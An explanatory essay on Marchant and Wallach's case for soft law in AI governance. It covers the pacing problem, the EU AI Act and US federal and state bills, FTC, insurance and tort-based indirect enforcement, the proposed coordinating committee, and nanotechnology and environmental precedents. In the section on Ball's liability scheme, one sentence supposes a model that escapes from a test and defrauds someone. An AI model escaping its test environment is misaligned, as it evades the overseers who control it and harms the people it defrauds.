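# Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach's Case for Soft Law in AI Governance

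## Why Marchant and Wallach think soft law is the practical choice

Soft law sets substantive expectations that government cannot directly enforce, through instruments such as technical standards, codes of conduct, professional guidelines and certification programs. Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and court rulings, which government can enforce. The Asilomar AI Principles, 23 statements that researchers agreed on at a California conference in 2017, are soft law, so a company faces no legal penalty for ignoring them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is hard law. It bans some uses of AI and attaches duties to others, and companies that break it risk a fine.

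Gary Marchant, a law professor, directs the Center for Law, Science and Innovation at Arizona State University. Wendell Wallach is an ethicist who worked for many years at Yale's bioethics center. They argue that soft law will provide most AI governance, at least at first, because binding law is too slow and too narrow. They made this argument about emerging technologies in general in *Coordinating Technology Governance*, a 2015 article in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. Marchant (2019) then applied it specifically to AI in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

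### The argument

Marchant's case against relying on traditional regulation has five premises.

1. AI crosses industries, agencies and borders, so no single regulator can take charge of it.
2. Many of its risks fall under no agency's mandate. Regulators mostly deal with health, safety and the environment. Marchant's list of orphans includes technological unemployment, human-machine relationships, biased algorithms and existential risk from superintelligence.
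3. AI develops faster than legislatures, regulators and courts can respond. This is the pacing problem.
4. Its risks, benefits and direction are all highly uncertain, which makes it hard to write rules in advance.
5. States compete with one another over AI and hesitate to slow their own firms.

He concluded from these that comprehensive regulation would not come "for some time", unless a disaster provoked a drastic and poorly suited response. Soft law would fill the gap. This is an argument by elimination, so it depends more on hard law being unavailable than on soft law being good.

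Marchant also sees advantages in soft law itself. An organisation can adopt or revise a code without going through formal rule-making. People can try several approaches at once and drop the ones that fail. Firms, critics and officials may cooperate where a regulation would set them against each other. A code can also address any concern the technology raises, since no statute limits its scope, and it can apply in many countries at once. In a later essay, *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), Marchant used nanotechnology to warn against waiting for hard law. Fifteen years earlier, he had been in discussions where some people insisted that only hard law would do, and the United States still had no hard law specific to nanotechnology when he wrote the essay.

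Marchant and Wallach prefer soft law, but they also see a place for government regulation. Marchant calls soft law a "second best" solution and says that governments should certainly pursue regulation of particular AI applications where it is feasible. The 2015 article gives government regulation an "essential role". Still, the coordinating committee that Marchant and Wallach propose would look for soft solutions first and turn to legislation only when those proved impossible or insufficient.

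Marchant and Wallach also acknowledge soft law's defects. Nobody has to comply, so the "good guys" take part and the "bad guys" stay out. The language is often too vague for anyone to measure compliance. Firms can use a code to look as if they are dealing with a problem when they are not. Soft law also reassures the public less than a regulator would. The 2015 article adds that it lacks the procedural rights of public participation that come with ordinary rule-making. That complaint is still current. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) concerned the private bodies that write technical standards for the AI Act. Marchant thinks indirect enforcement, for example by insurers or journals, can partly make up for the lack of any obligation to comply. He treats vagueness as largely unavoidable while the technology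 is changing.

### The forecast and the record since 2019

Marchant expected only sporadic, piecemeal regulation of AI "over the next few years", and Europe is the obvious counterexample. In April 2018 the European Commission declined to propose new AI rules, which Marchant cited as evidence that governments favoured soft law. Three years later the Commission proposed the AI Act. The final text, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems across sectors according to their risk and adds duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It appeared five and a half years after Marchant's prediction, which is about the longest period that "the next few years" could describe.

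The Act has been slow to take effect, however. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the bans took effect in February 2025, the chapter on general-purpose models in August 2025 and most other rules in August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems, which are the core of the Act, will take effect in December 2027 for one group and in August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety law already covers. The EU postponed them in mid-2026 through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) says that the Act overregulates and that the amendment only gave Brussels more time. If the timetable holds, the Act will take full effect more than nine years after Marchant's paper.

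The pacing problem affected the drafting of the EU's AI Act. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the EU "scrambled" to modify the Act when generative models arrived. Lawmakers still covered those models in the same bill, so the technology outpaced the draft but not the whole legislative process.

At the federal level in the United States, the forecast has held up well. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed one enacted statute as of December 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. It is the kind of piecemeal law Marchant had in mind. House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee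 this Summer*. By 4 December, three serious bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, had been proposed but not enacted. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Most measures in the strongest of them, the SAFE AI Act, would not take effect until 18 months after passage.

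The forecast has proved right, but two details in this record count against Marchant's premises. First, Congress could fix the absence of a responsible agency by creating a regulator and giving it a mandate. Second, Congress has lacked agreement, but it can sometimes draft quickly. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that one of the three bills, the FRONTIER Act, went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks.

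The states tried to go faster. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that, in the summary of PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), sought to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination by putting obligations on developers. It never took effect. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 against what he regarded as a patchwork of state AI laws. National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) lists federal funding pressure and a preemption strategy, that is, a plan for federal law to override state law, among its elements. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, gives the sequence that followed:

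- The Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It was the only agency to meet the order's March deadline.
- Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, and two weeks later the Justice Department intervened against the state law.
- Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked it.

Colorado repealed and replaced its AI Act on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC* that the replacement is narrower and applies from 1 January 2027. Its detailed rules were still in draft in October. Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, that businesses had only the attorney general's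 assurance that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

The executive order has achieved much less elsewhere. Jung notes that only Congress can broadly preempt state AI laws, and the Senate had already rejected a moratorium on them by 99 votes to 1. California, New York and Texas all have AI statutes.

Colorado's legislators passed a broad AI law and then gave it up after a lawsuit and federal opposition, so the pace of the technology did not stop them. Of Marchant's five premises, the reluctance of competing countries to burden their own firms explains this episode best, since under the White House framework of March 2026, state laws should not act contrary to a strategy for "global AI dominance". The argument by elimination would show that soft law is necessary if governments were unable to regulate AI, but if they are able and choose not to, it shows only that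 soft law is the default until the politics change.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the start of a political shift in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unprecedented cyber capabilities. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited a summer of AI incidents in a letter to the Senate and said that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. Marchant had allowed that a disaster could trigger drastic regulation. So far the alarm has led to bills and executive action. A White House body known as the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues say that approval before release is, in effect, the administration's current approach. Marchant's choice between slow rule-making and voluntary codes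 does not easily account for an executive that moves this fast without a new statute.

### Has California hardened a voluntary norm?

Marchant expects some soft law to harden, meaning that voluntary norms become binding through statute, regulation or court decisions. His 2019 example, a California resolution "expressing support" for the Asilomar principles, was weak because it bound nobody.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is a much better candidate. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and violations carry civil penalties. Several leading developers had published such frameworks before any statute required them to. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models this way.

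The order of events fits the claim that soft law hardens into binding law, but only part of the norm has hardened. A developer must now have a framework and follow it, but can still largely choose its own risk thresholds. The sequence also doesn't prove that the voluntary frameworks caused the law. California's legislature may have wanted a safety statute anyway and used the frameworks as a convenient model. SB 53 is fair evidence that soft law can supply the text for hard law, but weaker evidence that it leads legislatures to pass hard law.

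### How quickly soft law arrives

The first advantage Marchant claims for soft law is speed, which can be tested against an example in his own paper. In January 2019 he reported that committees at IEEE, the engineering society, were working on fourteen AI ethics standards, all due by the end of 2021. IEEE approved five of them in 2020 or 2021: the standards on ethical design processes (7000), transparency (7001), employers' data (7005), robot ontologies (7007) and wellbeing (7010).

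At least five did not. The data privacy standard is dated 2022 in the AI Standards Hub's catalogue. IEEE approved the algorithmic bias standard in December 2024, according to its approvals notice. The standard on fail-safe design also dates from 2024, and the one on machine-readable privacy terms from 2025. The standard on rating the trustworthiness of news sources is still unfinished, according to IEEE's *PARs Under Development*, a committee's list of its projects. The status of the other four, on student data, personal AI agents, nudging and facial analysis, is unclear.

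The bias standard is the most awkward case for Marchant. Its committee was already at work when he wrote and needed almost six more years to finish, whereas the EU took about three years to get the AI Act from proposal to publication.

European standards have done worse, with larger consequences. A firm that follows a harmonised standard, which private European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, eighteen months after the original deadline, and the rest were still in development. The Digital Omnibus cites this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

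Soft law does have a speed advantage, mostly when it requires little of the organizations that adopt it. Google announced seven AI principles in June 2018 without needing anyone else's consent, but such principles are vague, which Marchant admits is one of soft law's defects. A standard precise enough for an auditor to check takes years, because experts have to draft it and reach consensus.

### Whether law needs to keep pace at all

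Dickinson (2026) criticizes the argument on different grounds in *Law Proofing the Future*, an article in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*. He accepts the pacing problem as a description of rule-making and cites Marchant and Wallach on it. Agencies must do so much analysis and review, and prepare for so much litigation, that a rule may be outdated by the time they issue it. He concludes that lawmakers should mostly stop writing rules for particular technologies.

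The reasoning depends on the legal distinction between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, specifies in advance what is required, so someone has to rewrite it when the facts change. A standard, such as "reasonable care", lets a court decide what is required once it knows the facts. Negligence, product liability and misrepresentation are standards of this kind, and they apply to chatbots as they did to elevators, with no need to amend them for each new model. Dickinson would let innovation proceed and have courts respond once someone is hurt.

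This seriously weakens one step of Marchant's argument. Slow rule-making leaves a gap only where general law doesn't apply, and general law already covers fraud, defamation and defective products. Colorado's new act is slightly closer to Dickinson's position, since PYMNTS describes it as shifting attention from the technology to the outcomes AI systems produce.

But courts have a pacing problem too, as Dickinson's own case study shows. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to catch hackers and in 1996 extended it to practically any machine on the internet. On a broad reading, an employee who checked personal email at work might have broken federal law. Lower courts disagreed for years, and the Supreme Court settled the point only in 2021. Dickinson reasonably blames the statute, but the courts took 25 years to repair it.

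His remedy also requires a plaintiff with a recognised injury and a harm that money can compensate for afterwards. Several of the risks Marchant lists do not meet both conditions. Mass unemployment from automation is not a tort, and a lawsuit could not remedy an existential catastrophe. The pacing premise therefore holds for diffuse and irreversible harms, but it is much weaker for the ordinary injuries that courts already handle.

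Some supporters of legislation now use the premise too. In a press release on the FRONTIER Act carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom says that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He gives this as a reason to pass the bill, because it would rely on independent verifiers rather than fix detailed rules in the statute.

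## Two proposed repairs: indirect enforcement and a coordinating committee

Marchant and Wallach think two of soft law's weaknesses can be repaired, namely that nobody enforces it and that too many programs run without coordination. They propose indirect enforcement, in which someone who controls something a firm needs, such as an insurer or a court, presses it to follow voluntary rules. They would also set up a governance coordinating committee (GCC) for each technology to get the programs working together. Wallach and Marchant (2018) connect the two proposals in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, where the committee would bring insurers, publishers, funders and officials together to apply the pressure.

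### Broken promises and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company says publicly that it follows a code and then doesn't, the FTC can treat the statement as deceptive. Wallach and Marchant propose using this power to enforce a code of best practice for AI. A GCC would help create the code, and companies would sign it knowing that the FTC could pursue those who broke it.

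The FTC has applied this theory to AI, but to narrower promises. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app company that had told users it would apply facial recognition only if they turned it on. The company had to delete the models it had built from users' pictures. The FTC does not yet seem to have brought a case against a company for breaking an AI code of conduct or its own safety framework.

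Taken alone, this channel gives firms a reason to promise less. A company that never signs a code can't be caught breaking it, and a company that signs something vague is nearly as safe. Makers of self-driving cars fit this pattern. Marchant (2025) reports in *Swords and Shields* that experts from vehicle manufacturers helped write the safety standards for these cars, yet no manufacturer had publicly committed to any of them. He attributes this to the resources and legal responsibility that a commitment involves.

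Two things limit the problem. The FTC can pursue an unfair practice even when a company has made no promise, as it did in 2023 when it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years over false shoplifting alerts. And California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, though they can still write a modest one.

### Insurers, buyers, journals and funders

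An insurer can refuse to cover a firm that takes no precautions. Wallach and Marchant use nanotechnology as their model, where liability insurers, mindful of the asbestos disaster, increasingly required clients to run a risk management program. Those programs often included a commitment to a voluntary standard or code.

Tournas and Bowman (2021), in *AI Insurance*, also expect insurers to act as "quasi-regulators" of AI, but the nanotechnology history they recount is less encouraging. Munich Re, Swiss Re and Lloyd's all published early reports on the risks of nanomaterials, but insurers then mostly adjusted existing policies. Lexington Insurance launched a policy for nanomaterial manufacturers in 2010 and appears to have dropped it since. Tournas and Bowman also found no insurance programs in a database of 634 soft law programs for AI.

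Insurers have since started to respond to AI, partly by excluding it. According to State of AI's *Compliance and Regulatory Landscape for AI-Generated Code*, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, released forms in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers were also adding exclusions to policies for company directors and for professional errors, while cyber insurers were still confirming cover. An exclusion doesn't enforce a code, because a careful firm loses its cover along with a careless one. Exclusions could help indirectly if firms then have to buy specialist cover that comes with conditions. One provider of such cover is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, which ties insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. This is the mechanism Marchant and Wallach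 had in mind, but the market is very young.

Large buyers can write a standard into their contracts. Much of the pressure to follow ISO 9001, a quality management standard, comes from customers who buy only from certified firms. The US government has used its purchasing power on AI in a similar way. A July 2025 executive order required agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", though the White House wrote these principles itself rather than taking them from a voluntary code.

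Publishers could refuse papers that breach a professional code, and funders could withhold grants. Both have happened in AI research. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist that covers ethics and can reject papers on ethical grounds. Since 2020, Stanford's institute for human-centered AI has released certain grants only after applicants go through an ethics review. Neither measure puts much pressure on the companies that build the most capable models, because these companies pay for their own research and can publish it on their own websites.

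### What a court would do with a private standard

Marchant has worked out the role of courts in much more detail. His 2025 article uses the example of self-driving cars. The federal road safety regulator has no dedicated safety standards for these cars and has called such standards premature. Marchant doubts the standards would work, because federal vehicle standards must rest on objective, repeatable tests and self-driving cars are most dangerous in situations that nobody anticipated.

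Private bodies have written standards instead. UL, a safety standards organisation, published UL 4600 in April 2020 and revised it within two years. It requires the manufacturer to write a safety case, made up of claims about the hazards the car will avoid, an argument for why it avoids them, and evidence such as test results. The manufacturer can choose its own engineering.

Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, who sues for negligence and defective design. Both claims depend on what was reasonable, and a jury has little idea what reasonable driving software looks like.

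If the manufacturer followed UL 4600, it can offer that as evidence of due care. The pedestrian's lawyers can reply that the standard was outdated, that the industry had not generally accepted it, or that it favoured manufacturers. They can also argue that it did not address the failure that caused this crash, and a court may exclude a standard for that reason. Even if the court admits the evidence, the jury can still find against the manufacturer.

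If the manufacturer ignored UL 4600, the pedestrian's lawyers can use the standard against it. Marchant cites a New Jersey case about stairs that fell short of a voluntary standard. The court accepted that the standard was not binding, but held that failing to meet it was enough evidence of a defect to go to a jury. A manufacturer can rebut this evidence too. Ronen Avraham, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2026, gives the example of a manufacturer that had adopted an even better safety regime.

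Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation when a defendant acted recklessly or wantonly, and a firm that followed the best available standard can usually show that it did neither. Marchant says that most states treat compliance as a presumptive defence. Exceptions include manufacturers that resisted a safer design to save money or knew of a remaining danger but gave no warning. Refusing to follow a standard may help justify punitive damages. Marchant thinks this prospect would worry car makers most, because jurors tend to fear exotic technologies and to punish companies whose products were sold as safer and then hurt someone.

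Most of this is existing law, and Marchant wants courts to apply it to self-driving cars. Pennsylvania is the exception because its Supreme Court does not let manufacturers use industry standards as a defence in strict liability cases.

A tort plaintiff has an advantage over the FTC because the plaintiff can rely on a standard the manufacturer never promised to follow. But the argument is partly circular. Courts give more weight to a standard that the whole industry has accepted, and the point of giving UL 4600 legal weight is to get the industry to accept it. Marchant imagines a plaintiff's lawyer telling the jury that competitors conformed, but this would be hard to prove because, by his own account, no competitor had publicly committed to doing so. No one certified compliance with these standards either, so a jury would have to decide for itself whether a complicated safety case met them.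 Marchant lists both adoption and proof of compliance among the unresolved questions.

For AI in general, the most likely benchmarks are the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that NIST's framework could carry legal weight because American courts consider what practice is reasonable, not only what is common. But the framework is much looser than UL 4600. *AI Malpractice* (2024) quotes the legal scholar Bryan Choi's complaint that much about it remains "underdetermined" and that it is not a checklist. A firm could easily claim to have followed it, and a plaintiff would struggle to disprove the claim.

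Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, goes further and says that courts are already using such frameworks to define the standard of care. The evidence is thin, because the two decisions Fryc quotes on that point involve a school district and a cruise line, and both predate NIST's framework. They support a prediction about AI cases, and Marchant uses similar decisions the same way.

### Shields written into statute

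In *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, Marchant and Buckwald propose that state legislatures shield from liability AI systems that conform to recognised, comprehensive risk management standards. They argue that states face a dilemma because the federal government isn't regulating AI and threatens states that do, while a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation. Under their proposal, states would not have to write their own technical rules, and firms would have a reason to adopt existing ones.

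UL 4600 requires an argument that a particular car is safe, whereas a management standard such as ISO 42001 mostly concerns the organisation's processes. A firm with good processes can still release a dangerous product, so a shield for following them is harder to justify than one for a persuasive safety case.

Several states have already put voluntary standards into their AI laws, in quite different ways. The table follows Fryc's survey.

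| State | Role of outside standards | Effect on the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado (original act) | Deployers had to align a risk program with NIST's framework, ISO 42001 or an equivalent | A duty, plus a defence against the attorney general |
| Texas | Following NIST's framework or an equivalent is optional | A defence |
| California | Large frontier developers say whether and how far they use outside standards | Disclosure only |
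| New York | Developers say how they handle outside standards | Disclosure only |
| Montana | Deployers in critical infrastructure need a risk framework that considers outside standards | A duty |

Colorado's version never took effect, and a working group had already cut the references to outside standards from its proposed revision. Texas comes closest to rewarding compliance, but only its attorney general can enforce the act, so the defence doesn't stop an injured person from bringing an ordinary tort claim. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont are nearer to what Marchant and Buckwald want. Fryc says they would protect developers from product liability suits if they test and audit their systems in line with industry best practice and file a data sheet with the attorney general. The sheet would cover training data, foreseeable risks and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts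 to make the system misbehave). Deployers would need only a suitable risk management framework.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving developers stronger protection against a narrower set of claims. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety and security standards. Developers could opt in, and the private body would audit them every year. A certified developer could not be sued in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body revoked the protection for non-compliance.

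Under this plan, someone defrauded by a person using a certified model could not sue the developer, but someone defrauded by a model that had itself escaped from a test could. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators aren't liable for their customers' frauds. He also argues that negligence law is a poor fit because it depends on which harms were foreseeable, and almost any human misdeed is a foreseeable use of intelligence.

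Marchant would have a jury decide after the accident, with the standard as evidence, while Ball would have a certifier decide beforehand. Ball's approach gives developers more certainty but relies heavily on the certifier's honesty. Several private certifiers would compete for developers' business, so one could attract customers by being lenient. To guard against this, the commission would audit the certifiers and could revoke the licence of any that ignored violations. Avraham once proposed an even more demanding arrangement for medicine, in which doctors who followed approved guidelines would be immune and the writers of bad guidelines would be liable. He thinks full immunity would be riskier for car makers because they are large firms that influence the standards they follow.

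All these shields matter to firms only if they fear being sued. Lowenstein Sandler's *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (2026) says that the White House framework would stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, which the law firm reads as a liability shield. If Congress enacted this provision, developers would get much of the protection that Ball wants them to earn through certification, even without being certified.

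The other main channels also depend on binding law. The FTC acts under a statute, and liability insurers care about their clients' conduct because courts award damages. This doesn't refute Marchant, because the law involved is general and mostly old. But it means indirect enforcement is weakest where general law is weakest, as with mass unemployment.

### A committee to conduct the orchestra

Wallach and Marchant compare the GCC to an orchestra conductor, who plays no instrument but gets the players to perform together. Their 2018 paper gives it seven functions:

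1. Collect and report all significant programs and proposals for governing AI.
2. Find the gaps, overlaps and inconsistencies among them.
3. Give early warning of problems that no program covers.
4. Score programs on their metrics and on whether they meet their stated goals.
5. Provide a forum where stakeholders discuss governance and produce recommendations and roadmaps.
6. Serve as a trusted source of information for the media, the public and scholars.
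7. Convene the interested parties on a specific problem to negotiate a joint program for it.

The committee would have no power to make rules, but the *Issues in Science and Technology* article explains how the committee's duty to look for soft solutions first could give it leverage. It could warn an industry that, without credible self-governance, the committee would propose laws and oversight agencies, which were likely to be more bureaucratic and less adaptable. Legislators would take the proposal more seriously knowing that the committee had tried the alternatives. The threat works only if the industry believes that legislators will act, and Congress's record on AI has given companies little reason to believe that.

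The nearest precedent Marchant and Wallach found was the International Council on Nanotechnology, or ICON. It ran forums for interested groups, a database of studies on the risks of nanomaterials and a wiki of good handling practices. Its main income was a $50,000 annual fee from industry members, which made some NGOs reluctant to take part. ICON had closed by 2015. It concentrated on science and risk management, whereas a GCC would concentrate on the governance programs themselves.

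Marchant and Wallach raise the obvious objections to their committee themselves. They suggest funding it through legislation, a private foundation, or a mixture like that of the Health Effects Institute, which the Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry fund jointly. They think industry money alone would probably be a mistake, though a neutral intermediary might make it safer. They admit that the committee's credibility and influence would each depend on the other, and they hope that respected retired leaders from industry, government, the military or universities would get it started. They also ask to whom the committee would be accountable, but offer only a steering committee of stakeholders.

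They concede that some readers will find this too complicated or "hopelessly naive", and reply that a pilot project could work out the details. That is a fair reason to try one, but it leaves the question about accountability open. Three years later, Wallach and Marchant still left funding, staffing and the role of government to whoever negotiated a specific proposal.

### What became of the committee

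Wallach started a project in 2016 to build global infrastructure for AI and robotics. The authors had first proposed the GCC as a national body, but the project made it an international committee with regional partners. The 2018 paper proposed a global congress as the forerunner to this committee, with algorithmic transparency as a suitable first topic. The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation* recommended that this International Congress for the Governance of AI meet by November 2019.

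The meeting was postponed to April 2020. The City of Prague expected up to 450 participants at the National Museum (*Prague co-organises ICGAI Congress*). Because of the pandemic, the organisers cancelled the event about six weeks beforehand and held online sessions in 2021. The congress was meant to lead to a coordinating body, but it produced another proposal for one, a Global Governance Network for AI, which ICGAI describes as the main proposal to come out of the initiative.

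Growing international activity was another obstacle, alongside the pandemic. In Carnegie Council's *Agile Global Governance* (2020), Wallach recalled that very little was happening internationally when planning began, but the UN, the OECD, the G7 and others had since begun organising independently in the field. In Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021), he said the UN's planned advisory body looked very similar to his own group's network, and wondered whether it would be effective.

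Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, returned to the idea in 2023. They backed a Global AI Observatory, which Geoff Mulgan and colleagues had proposed earlier that year, and named the GCC among its predecessors. The observatory would begin with six tasks:

- keep a global database of AI incidents
- register the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects
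- gather data on matters such as investment and uses
- convene working groups on AI's effects in areas such as jobs and education
- draft model laws and help governments adapt them
- publish an annual report

Most of this concerns AI itself, whereas the GCC was mainly meant to track the rules. Wallach and colleagues had also become less satisfied with soft law. They wrote that the situation "cries out" for international hard law with enforcement authority, and treated soft measures as interim steps.

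Nobody appears to have created a GCC for AI. The closest equivalents are two bodies that the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and write an annual report, which must not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and other stakeholders together to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Its first meetings are set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

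The Dialogue covers the GCC's function as a forum. The Panel can give early warnings and may become a trusted source, although it studies the technology and its effects more than the programs that govern it. Neither UN body has a mandate to keep a full catalogue of those programs, find the gaps and contradictions between them, score them or broker a joint program for a neglected problem. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory does part of the cataloguing for national policies, but Wallach and colleagues object that the OECD doesn't represent all countries. Scoring is the GCC function most important to indirect enforcement, because an insurer or a judge has to know whether a code is any good before relying on it.

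## What older technologies and a count of 634 AI programs show

Marchant's center at Arizona State commissioned histories of soft law in four older fields, then counted and classified the soft law written for AI by the end of 2019.

The histories appeared in a 2020 special issue of the law journal *Jurimetrics*. According to ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law*, Diana Bowman covered nanotechnology, Yvonne Stevens the life sciences, Cary Coglianese the environment and Adam Thierer information and communication technology. Thierer writes in his abstract, posted in Technology Liberation Front's *New Jurimetrics Article* (2021), that American policymakers increasingly rely on soft law because hard law struggles to keep up. Their growing use of soft law is weak evidence that it works, though.

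Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas (2020), in *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance*, looked for the factors that lead people to put soft law into practice in the four fields. In his later Carnegie Council essay, Marchant singles out credible indirect enforcement and perceived legitimacy as making a program more effective. *Soft law 2.0*, a post about the project on the OECD's AI policy site, adds that organisations comply to avoid stricter law or to protect their reputation.

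### Stem cells and video games

Marchant's favourite example of successful soft law is in stem cell research. To publish in a top journal, scientists must show that they followed agreed research standards, the best known of which come from the International Society for Stem Cell Research. This works because scientists' careers depend on publication and a few journals matter most. Marchant explains how a voluntary rule can get its force, but he gives no compliance figures to measure the effect.

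Journals also have little influence over a researcher who is willing to go without publishing in them. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had created gene-edited babies, despite a broad scientific consensus that it was too early to try. Journals could refuse to publish his paper, but his punishment came from a Chinese criminal court.

Video game ratings, which the OECD post mentions only briefly, are a better-documented success. The American industry set up its rating system in 1994, while Congress was considering a bill to create a federal one. The FTC later tested the system by sending teenagers into shops to try to buy games rated for players aged 17 and over. In 2000, 85% of them succeeded, and by 2013 only 13% did. Several states passed laws against such sales in the meantime, so the industry faced a legal threat for much of that period, although courts struck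 the laws down.

### A voluntary program that few firms joined

In January 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked every firm that made, imported, processed or used engineered nanomaterials to report what it knew about their properties, hazards and uses, and how it managed the risks. The EPA also asked for volunteers to sponsor new safety tests.

The EPA expected between a quarter and a half of roughly 600 firms, or 150 to 300, to take part, according to WilmerHale's *US EPA Asks Nanomaterial Firms to Submit Hazard and Exposure Data* (2008), a law firm's note to clients. By the six-month deadline, 16 companies and trade associations had made submissions. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) counted 29 by December 2008, covering 123 materials. Even if all 29 were individual firms, they would be about 5% of the 600. Only four companies volunteered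 for the testing.

EPA staff compared the submissions with two public databases of nanomaterials and estimated that about 90% of the materials likely to be on the market were missing from the submissions. The estimate is rough because the databases were also incomplete. Very few submissions included toxicity studies.

The EPA had tried to recruit companies, contacting more than 150 and presenting the program at over 30 meetings. The program did give the agency information that it could not otherwise have collected within a year, and the EPA called it successful for that reason. But the EPA's advisory committee had put the participation rate first among its tests of success, and the program clearly failed that test. A similar British scheme drew nine submissions in its first 16 months.

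A WilmerHale note shows why a sensible firm might have stayed out. The EPA estimated that a typical firm would need 150 hours for each material. A submission could also reveal that the firm had broken chemical safety law, for example by making a new substance without notifying the EPA, and the EPA refused to promise leniency. WilmerHale also warned that low participation could lead to compulsory reporting. But that threat applied to the whole industry, while each firm that joined took on the work and legal risk itself, so each had a reason to leave joining to the others.

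The EPA carried out the threat in January 2017, when it issued a rule under the Toxic Substances Control Act requiring companies to report similar information about nanomaterials they already made or processed, and to report new ones in advance. Marchant's 2021 remark that the United States still had no nano-specific hard law was therefore wrong as stated. By 2008 the EPA was also issuing binding orders on individual new nanomaterials, and some of these orders limited the materials' uses or required protective equipment. The city of Berkeley had also acted on its own.

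The remark holds in a narrower sense, because Congress had passed no statute to control the risks of nanotechnology, and the 2017 rule requires information but not safety measures. The rule also came nine years after the voluntary program, which supports Marchant's point about pace. In *Nanotechnology Governance*, Paddock (2014) saw hard law playing a somewhat larger role by then but "few signs of acceleration".

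Malloy (2012), in *Soft Law and Nanotechnology*, treats the EPA program as an example of soft law that lays the groundwork for hard law, because the government needs information before it can write a sensible rule. The later rule fits this description, but it is an unusual case of hardening. Marchant usually has in mind a norm that becomes binding after people have accepted it, whereas the EPA made reporting compulsory after most firms had declined to report voluntarily. In *'Soft Law' Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (2014), Marchant called participation in such programs, and their impact, disappointingly limited, and proposed using liability and insurance to increase participation.

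### What environmental programs achieved

Data on environmental soft law are much better. Coglianese (2020), in *Environmental Soft Law as a Governance Strategy*, reviewed three of the most established voluntary programs, all of which use outside certifiers. He chose them partly because researchers had studied them well, so they are not a random sample.

ISO 14001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. A firm sets its own goals, plans how to reach them, checks its progress and adjusts. It does not have to perform better than the law already requires. More than 485,000 facilities worldwide were certified, but only about 7,500 of them were in the United States, equal to about 2% of the at least 370,000 facilities there that pollute enough to need an air or water permit.

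The certificate's effect is hard to measure because firms that volunteer are probably more committed to begin with. After correcting for this statistically, the political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski found that certified facilities spent, on average, one week less out of compliance with environmental law. On toxic emissions, certified facilities did at most about three percentiles better than the rest. Coglianese thinks even these gains could partly reflect tidier paperwork.

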